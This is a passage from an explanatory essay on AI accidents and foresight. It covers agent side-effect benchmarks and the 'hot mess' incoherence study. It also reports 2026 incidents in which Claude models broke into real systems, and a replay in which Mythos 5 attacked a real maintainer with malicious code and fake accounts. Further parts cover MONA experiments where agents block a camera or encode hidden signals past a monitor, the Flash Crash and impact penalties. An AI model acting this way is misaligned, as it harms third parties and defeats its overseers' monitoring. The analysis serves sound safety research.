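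Researchers first tested this in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one that DeepMind published in 2017, a box blocked the agent's way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route left it movable. The agent's reward depended only on how quickly it reached its goal, so the shortest route earned the most reward.

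### Damage by software agents

AI agents now work with people's real files, calendars and email. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write code, uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which the agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Completing the task adds to the danger because a user who sees it finished may not look for damage.

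*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents cause unauthorised side effects in office work. Each of the 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks in the test has a trap, such as an ambiguous request or an easy way to change the wrong item or do more than the user asked. A program checked the record of each run for whether the agent had reached the goal and whether it had stayed within its authority. Eleven leading language models attempted every task, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs had unauthorised side effects. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and averaged 8.4% on the others. The worst model's rate was 4.7 times the best model's, even though the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

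Since every task contained a trap, the rates are probably lower in ordinary use. But an agent could have avoided this damage without predicting far ahead, for example by asking which meaning the user intended when a request could mean two things.

Real accidents show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed users' reports of agents damaging files. The agent had overwritten something in 44% of the reports and deleted something in 39%, in some cases an entire drive. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In reports that showed when the user found out, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people rarely report damage they haven't discovered.

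### Are more intelligent systems less coherent?

Many of these accidents look like blunders that serve no purpose. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that such blunders, rather than determined pursuit of a wrong goal, would be the typical failure of advanced AI. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, he writes that he expects AIs to become "more of a hot mess" as they become smarter. He had asked one group of people to rank various AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by how coherently they behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This could reflect people's impressions more than actual coherence, since it is hard to see a single purpose in the behaviour of something complicated.

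Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the conjecture on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

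| Settings chosen | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 and 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 10 and 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The agent in the top row reliably does the wrong thing, as if it had the wrong goal. The agent in the second row makes errors of the same size but in no consistent direction. The bottom two rows show that error-incoherence can rise while both kinds of error fall, as long as bias falls faster.

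Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could partly explain this, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

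Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Separately, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The models seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

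Averaging E attempts reduces variance to about 1/E of its original value but leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impossible in the real world, because an agent can't average over repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a database.

The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but this goes further than their evidence. The tasks had well-defined right answers, and the team thinks the models' training goals matched them reasonably well. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would cause most of the remaining errors as models improve, because greater skill would remove the other kinds. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often developers will train powerful systems on the wrong goal. The tested models are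 also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The consistency of errors still affects how much damage they do. Over many small actions, random errors partly cancel, while a consistent error adds up. But randomness is worse when a single mistake is irreversible, as with releasing the dangerous genome, because if copies of an AI err independently, it is more likely that at least one will release it. Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that on hard problems, copies of one system may disagree more often than we would expect from their shared design.

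### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 several AI models did real damage, or tried to, in ways that looked neither random nor malicious. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models were looking for a hidden piece of data and extended their search to systems unrelated to the test.

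In July 2026 Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' aims, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It found that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued their task even though this could cause harm.

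The models differed in how they went wrong.

- Claude Mythos 5 kept going despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When other copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise it as real.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it realised its mistake and stopped immediately. But when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on, so its good behaviour may have been luck.
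- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious. The incidents were therefore rare, but the models in these tests also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to its products. It also found that an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as posing no risk to real people.

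### The UK replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

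In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers paused the task just before the attack and added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules.

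After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it still attacked. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios to see how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

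| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
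| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable version might overcome the obstacles. The newer Claude models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because these models often recognised that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. In a different simulation by Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more readily than it would have in reality, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

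### Failing to foresee harm and failing to act on it

One way to test whether an agent merely lacks foresight is to tell it what harm will follow and see whether it stops. The UK replay comes close to this test. More information changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but not whether it attacked, so a lack of foresight can't be the whole explanation.

The result doesn't show that the model understood the harm and did not care. While working on the task, it often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model could probably have predicted the harm if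 asked, but nothing in the task prompted it to do so. This resembles Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest".

The historical cases differ in the same way. A forecast might have stopped India's farmers from giving diclofenac to their cattle, but Mao went ahead with the sparrow campaign despite having one.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks is part of the cause, but they had no access to the details of that training. If they are right, better prediction would not make such a model much safer. A stronger model might also find better arguments for carrying on. Clear prohibitions seem more useful, since the instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, but they only cover harms that someone has foreseen.

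These failures also don't fit well with the idea of AI as a hot mess. Hägele and colleagues would expect inconsistent errors on long, difficult tasks like the ones Mythos 5 worked on, but in the replay Mythos 5 attacked in every run where it wasn't explicitly told not to. In those runs it behaved like the agent that always sets the valve to 13. The internal research model was less consistent. It stopped once and usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

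### Short-sightedness as a safeguard

Short-sightedness may prevent harm as well as cause it. Barak and Edelman expect AI trained on short-term objectives to be safer, and other researchers have proposed making agents short-sighted on purpose.

The reason comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to rewards. Ordinarily the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

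reward now + all the rewards it expects later.

It may therefore learn to do something early that makes later rewards easier to get, including something its designers would hate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. Their agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + the overseer's approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future. The overseer can be a person, or a program that stands in for one. The agent can still carry out a long project, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

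In the simplest test of MONA, an agent in a grid world is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If the intended route takes 10 steps, it scores 0.90. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. Even if this takes 25 steps, it scores 1.75. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer did not approve of it.

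The other two experiments used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs passed. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

In the remaining test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described the finances of the applicant it was going to reject more negatively. A monitor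 that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA made decisions about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

MONA worked even when the overseer's foresight was imperfect. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates. The agent then had to plan a little further ahead to complete the task, but there was still a range of planning horizons over which it completed the task without cheating.

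An agent trained with MONA learns only steps its overseer understands, so it will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA's benefits didn't yet justify this loss, and recommended closer monitoring for the systems of that time.

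MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user who rates each answer. It does not guarantee that an agent will never scheme over many steps either, because it removes only one incentive to do so, and the agent could have learned to scheme elsewhere in its training.

The overseer must also base approval on predicted results, not on what happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary, the hidden signals about nationality came back. Basing approval on predictions prevents the agent from learning to manipulate results, but the agent also can't learn from results that the overseer failed to predict, so the overseer's foresight limits the agent's.

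### How far an agent plans and how far its effects reach

People who recommend short-sighted AI and people who fear it are partly talking about different things: how far ahead an agent plans when choosing its actions, and how far its effects reach, which depends on what it can act on and how long the results last.

| | Effects stay close | Effects reach far |
|---|---|---|
| Plans a step or two ahead | A thermostat | A farmer who gives a cow diclofenac |
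| Plans far ahead | A chess program | The campaign to eradicate smallpox |

An agent that doesn't plan far ahead is less likely to carry out a long scheme against the people in charge of it, because early steps such as disabling a sensor bring it no immediate benefit. This is an advantage if the agent may have bad aims. But a short plan can still have long-lasting effects. A farmer who gives a cow a painkiller may only want to relieve its pain that day, but the drug can kill vultures that later feed on the cow's carcass.

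The project in the earlier example brings 10 units of benefit a year for five years and does 200 units of harm in year 30. A purely short-sighted agent counts only the first year's 10 units, so it starts the project. In MONA, an overseer supplies the foresight. If the overseer knows about the later harm, the agent gets a reward of 10 and an approval of 40 − 200 = −160, a total of −150, and it refuses. If the overseer doesn't know about the harm, the approval is 40 and the total is 50, so the agent goes ahead. MONA protects against schemes that an overseer wouldn't understand, but not against harm that neither the agent nor the overseer can foresee.

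In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' goals stayed as narrow as the company intended. Their actions reached real organisations because of a faulty network setting. Isolating the test properly would have prevented this, however far ahead the models planned. Engineers can limit an agent's reach in other ways, such as allowing only actions that someone can undo or penalising the agent for changing its surroundings. But people often want an agent's effects to reach far. A new vaccine is valuable because it can protect millions of people for decades.

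## Whether unforeseen harm is noticed and stopped in time

The best reason to think poor foresight is less dangerous than bad aims is that people can stop a harm they didn't foresee, and a well-meaning agent will help them look for it. If such an agent finds out it is poisoning a river, it will stop, tell people and help with the clean-up. An agent with bad aims may hide the evidence or resist being switched off.

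People on AI safety forums sometimes argue that an AI that is bad at foreseeing side effects should make plenty of mistakes while it is still weak, because unlike a scheming AI, it won't wait until it is powerful to make them. People would then see the problem and fix it before the AI became unstoppable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

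Repairing a system after it causes trouble removes the flaws that show up early. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 90 that cause trouble within a year and ten that take 20 years to do so. After a few years of repairs, it has an excellent record but still has the ten slow flaws. Its owners are most likely to give it more to do at that point.

People may also keep using an AI system after a public failure. The AI Futures Project describes how the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace at which AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mostly at careful ones, such as hospitals.

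### Rate and delay

A simple model shows what decides whether correction comes in time:

harm = rate × (delay in noticing + delay in responding).

The harm becomes a catastrophe if it passes a point of no return before anyone stops it.

Suppose a new way of making fertiliser lets a by-product leak into a region's groundwater, and 1,000 tonnes of it would ruin the water permanently. People notice the leak after 60 days and need another 30 to trace and stop it. In one case, people expand production at an ordinary pace, and in the other, an AI expands it a hundred times as much in the same period.

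| | Human speed | A hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Leak per day | 1 tonne | 100 tonnes |
| Delay in noticing | 60 days | 60 days |
| Delay in responding | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total leak | 90 tonnes | 9,000 tonnes |
| Time until the water is ruined | 1,000 days | 10 days |

The mistake and the people watching for it are the same in both columns. At human speed, those people stop the leak with more than 900 tonnes to spare, but at the higher speed they are 80 days too late.

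A bigger leak is easier to notice, and noticing sooner helps a lot, but the total can still exceed the limit. Suppose people notice a leak once 50 tonnes have escaped, then take 30 days to respond. At human speed, they notice after 50 days, and the total comes to 80 tonnes. At the higher speed, they notice after half a day, but another 3,000 tonnes escape during the 30 days, bringing the total to about three times the limit.

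AI could speed up the response as well. If both delays also shrank to a hundredth, the total would be 90 tonnes again. The amount of harm therefore depends largely on whether people can speed up detection and repair as much as everything else. They can automate the reading of sensors, but some delays come from nature or politics. Lead and CFCs caused harm for decades before governments acted, and faster computers would have shortened only part of that delay.

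Delay matters even more when a harm spreads by itself. Something that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, so waiting for proof can use up all the time available to stop it, while the same wait does less damage when a harm grows steadily. The AI Futures Project compares people who dismiss AI risks as speculative with those who, in early March 2020, thought a pandemic was unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China.

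### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 100 companies each run one plant, and each operator has a 5% chance of making an error that causes a leak of a tonne a day for 90 days. On average five plants leak, for a total of 450 tonnes. The water would be ruined if at least 12 plants leaked. If the operators err independently, the chance of that is about 0.4%.

Now suppose copies of one AI run all the plants and make the same decision from the same information. The average leak is still 450 tonnes, but there is a 5% chance that every plant leaks and 9,000 tonnes escape, which makes the catastrophe about twelve times as likely.

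An error is harder to recognise when copies of the same software run every plant. If five of 100 fertiliser plants leak a by-product, investigators can compare them with the 95 that don't. If all 100 leak, the by-product may look like an ordinary feature of making fertiliser. But one software update can correct every copy, whereas 100 human operators would each have to learn the lesson.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also grant that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. These risks are part of their case against concentrating AI in a few hands.

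### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, too fast for any committee to intervene. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the CFTC and SEC (2010), the agencies that regulate American futures and securities markets.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, bets on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion in total. It set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company sold the contracts in 20 minutes, though an earlier sale of that size had taken it more than five hours.

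High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program used volume as its measure of how much the market could absorb, so this trading made it sell faster. The contract lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds.

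At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini contract for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Buyers returned, and CME Group, which owns the exchange, reports that the contract rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

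If the price had kept falling at the rate of those last 15 seconds, it would have halved in the time it took a person to call a halt ten minutes later. Regulators also had market-wide circuit breakers, but under their rules a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not trigger a halt.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, so some shares had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled all these trades that evening, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

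This is good evidence that people can contain a very fast failure, but they had large advantages. The exchange already measured the price, which was what was going wrong, and had set a limit beforehand. A five-second pause did almost no harm. It was also possible to undo the worst trades afterwards, which nobody can do with polluted groundwater. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), in *Recommendations Regarding Regulatory Responses to the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, agreed that the pause had worked but doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall. It asked regulators to consider a second, longer stage. By then regulators had introduced pauses of at least five minutes for any major share that moved 10% within five minutes.

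### Preparing for harm nobody can name

The exchange's safeguard worked without any forecast of what would cause the crash. Narayanan and Kapoor want much more protection of this kind. They favour resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Part of their reasoning is that trying to identify risks in advance suits AI poorly, because its risks are so hard to determine before people use it.

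Many of the methods in their essay come from engineering and computer security. Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. Under the principle of "least privilege", each program gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible and have monitors call in a person when something looks wrong. Governments can build early warning systems, require companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers. In the delay model, these measures reduce the rate, shorten a delay or move the point of no return further away.

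In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they call governments' efforts at resilience underwhelming, partly because so many separate bodies have to cooperate. They show that resilience could stop many harms in time, but by their own account much of it does not exist yet.

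The AI Futures Project also values such controls, but mainly for the early period, when AI is close to human ability. It expects a much more capable AI that opposed people to get around ordinary security. This concern applies less to a well-meaning agent, which has no wish to evade the controls. They could still fail if the agent acts too fast for them or damages something that no sensor monitors.

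### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause humanity's extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when an AI much more intelligent than people takes over. In an accumulative catastrophe, less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions might include misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. Kasirzadeh compares their gradual build-up to the proverbial frog in slowly heated water, and to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

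Suppose a society collapses if the total damage to its institutions reaches 100, and each year it repairs a tenth of the damage it has. If new disruptions add 3 a year, the damage levels off at 30, and if they add 6, it levels off at 60. Neither society looks close to collapse. But a war or financial crisis that adds 50 takes the first to 80, which it survives, and the second to 110, which it does not. The second society became unable to survive such a shock in about its seventeenth year, but nobody could have noticed this from any single event that year.

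Good intentions don't help much when many agents each cause a small harm. Each agent can be open about its own harm, and each harm can be too small to justify stopping, while nobody has the job of adding them up. The total might then go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse.

It is unclear how likely this is. Kasirzadeh leaves others to set the threshold, and the example ignores that societies often repair more when damage becomes obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with gradual harms but think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also object that her account depends heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests.

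### The value of waiting to find out

If people can't predict a harm but might learn about it later, they have a reason to avoid choices they can't undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or wait ten years to decide. Building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade and 40 afterwards, for a total of 50. If the valley is preserved, it is equally likely to prove worth 80, perhaps because of a rare plant, or nothing. Its expected value is 40, so building now looks better than preserving it.

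But if the government waits and finds out, it will keep the valley when it is worth 80 and build when it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth

½ × 80 + ½ × 40 = 60,

which beats building now. The opportunity to decide after learning is worth 20, and the government would have given it up without noticing if it had compared only the two averages. This holds even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

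The argument for waiting holds only if the government learns something in the meantime. If nobody studies the valley, the government will know no more in ten years than it does now, and it will only lose the first 10 by waiting. Letting time pass would also not have revealed what was killing India's vultures.

LawAI recommends keeping options open in AI policy because people are very uncertain about what transformative AI will be able to do and what risks it will bring. The reasoning is much the same as Arrow and Fisher's, although nobody can quantify it for AI.

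### Penalties for closing off options

Researchers have tried to build the same caution into an agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(nothing, s) − R(action, s), 0),

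where R is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent could reach state s after doing nothing or after taking the action. States that take more steps to reach count as harder.

The box in the earlier grid world shows how this works. Suppose for simplicity that the box can be in three places, any reachable place scores 1, and nothing can move the box out of the corner. Pushing it into the corner puts two of the three places out of reach, so the penalty is 2/3. Pushing it somewhere open incurs no penalty. If the short route earns 45 points, the long one earns 43 and the penalty has a weight of 30, the short route is worth only 25, so the agent takes the long one without its designers having to mention the box.

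If the designers compare the world with its starting state, rather than with how it would be if the agent had done nothing, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one of Krakovna's tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and an agent given the starting-state comparison takes the sushi away to stop the person eating it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure goals instead of states. They give the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

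adjusted reward = reward − λ × average of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|.

Q is the score the agent could expect on an extra goal after acting or after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent could score 6, 4 and 8 on three extra goals after doing nothing. Locking itself in a cupboard would change these scores to 1, 4 and 3, an average change of 3.3. Seizing a building's power supply would raise them to 10, 9 and 10, an average change of 3.7. So the agent is penalized for gaining power as well as for losing options, whereas Krakovna's formula counts only losses.

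Both teams began with tiny grid worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried a larger one, SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels about 25 squares across. Its cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so disturbing one can destroy a pattern that would otherwise last indefinitely. With a single random extra goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is encouraging, but a board of a few hundred squares is much simpler than a river or an economy.

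The penalties are also limited by what the agent has learned about the world, because it uses that knowledge to calculate Q and R. A bigger test would not remove this limit. If an AI doesn't know that diclofenac kills vultures, it will calculate that treating a cow with it closes off no options. Impact penalties mainly help when an agent could foresee a harm but its stated goal gives it no reason to avoid that harm. They help with poor foresight only if the agent also assumes the worst about actions it doesn't understand.

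### Which changes should count

Because of chaos, even moving a chair eventually changes the details of the weather everywhere. A penalty that counted every difference would therefore be almost as large for moving a chair as for draining a lake. Counting which exact states remain reachable doesn't help either, because no agent could restore a particular arrangement of clouds, whatever it did.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest penalising an agent for changing the probabilities of broad features of the world, rather than their actual values. Suppose July temperatures in Lisbon average 24 °C and typically vary by 1 °C from year to year. Moving a chair will change next July's figure, but nobody can say in which direction, so the distribution of likely temperatures stays the same and the penalty is zero. An industrial project that made the city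 2 °C warmer would shift the whole distribution, leaving only about 32% overlap with the old one. Greaves's cancelling argument relied on the same distinction between actual values and probabilities.

Someone still has to choose the features. Armstrong and Levinstein propose an enormous and varied list, hoping that any large change to the world would change at least one feature on it. Yet an agent could ruin one village without changing any national average. It could also add a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, which would hardly alter the probabilities unless the penalty gave extra weight to extreme outcomes. If a chaotic system can settle into several quite different patterns, the agent may be unable to tell whether its action will change the averages.

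People could also use a list like this to detect harm that the agent didn't foresee. They could track thousands of broad measures and compare places where a new practice has begun with places where it hasn't. In India, someone tracking rabies vaccine sales and the bacteria in town water might have noticed that something was wrong years before anyone could explain it.

### Starting small

Staged deployment makes that comparison possible. In the fertiliser example, suppose the AI may run only 1% of the planned plants for the first 90 days. The plants then leak 1 tonne a day instead of 100, and people stop the leak after 90 tonnes, the same total as at human speed. The AI is as fast as before, but its owners have limited how much it can do before the first results come in.

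Even if the first stage of use causes no harm, wider use may cause a lot. If 1,000 independent trials cause no harm, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3 in 1,000. At a rate just under that, a million further uses would cause nearly 3,000 harmful events. Before each expansion, it therefore makes sense to estimate how much damage the highest rate consistent with the results could do at the next scale.

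Small trials miss harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, and harms that depend on scale. A few hundred refrigerators full of CFCs would never have made a measurable hole in the ozone layer, and selling a few hundred E-mini contracts would not have crashed the market. Even the first release of an organism that can spread by itself may be irreversible, so testing has to take place in a sealed laboratory.

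Competition can also shorten the stages. A company that waits 90 days may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why the AI Futures Project gives so much weight to the boldest users. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could hold everyone back for long, because publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. The two recommend using any delay to strengthen defences.

### When waiting also does harm

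During the campaign against smallpox, a year's delay for extra tests would have led to a great many deaths. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues more generally that delay carries its own risks.

Suppose a new treatment would save a million lives a year, and a further year of testing would certainly reveal a hidden flaw that could kill 50 million people. Testing is worth the delay if the chance of the flaw is above

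1 million / 50 million = 2%.

If the test would catch the flaw only half the time, the threshold rises to 4%. If the flaw could kill all eight billion people, a test certain to catch it would be worth a year's delay at a one in 8,000 chance of the flaw, even without counting future generations. Caution is therefore easiest to justify when the flaw could do irreversible harm and the test is likely to catch it. Applying the same caution to every new product would lead to many deaths.

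Stopping can also be dangerous. An AI that switches off while running a power grid may cause the blackout it was trying to prevent. During the Flash Crash, each firm that shut down its trading system was being careful, but together they left some shares without buyers. An impact penalty that treats doing nothing as harmless would not account for this danger. Designers need to choose a fallback that suits the situation, such as handing the grid to its human operators or slowing down while someone checks.

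Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem with restricting AI itself. If developers make models useless for finding security flaws, defenders lose a tool, while determined attackers can train their own. But most of the precautions described here only limit or delay an action. A government can protect half the valley, a company can open one plant in a hundred, and researchers can feed a suspect drug to a few captive vultures while farmers wait for the result. Such steps sacrifice some of the benefit for a while, and they are most useful where somebody is measuring what happens.
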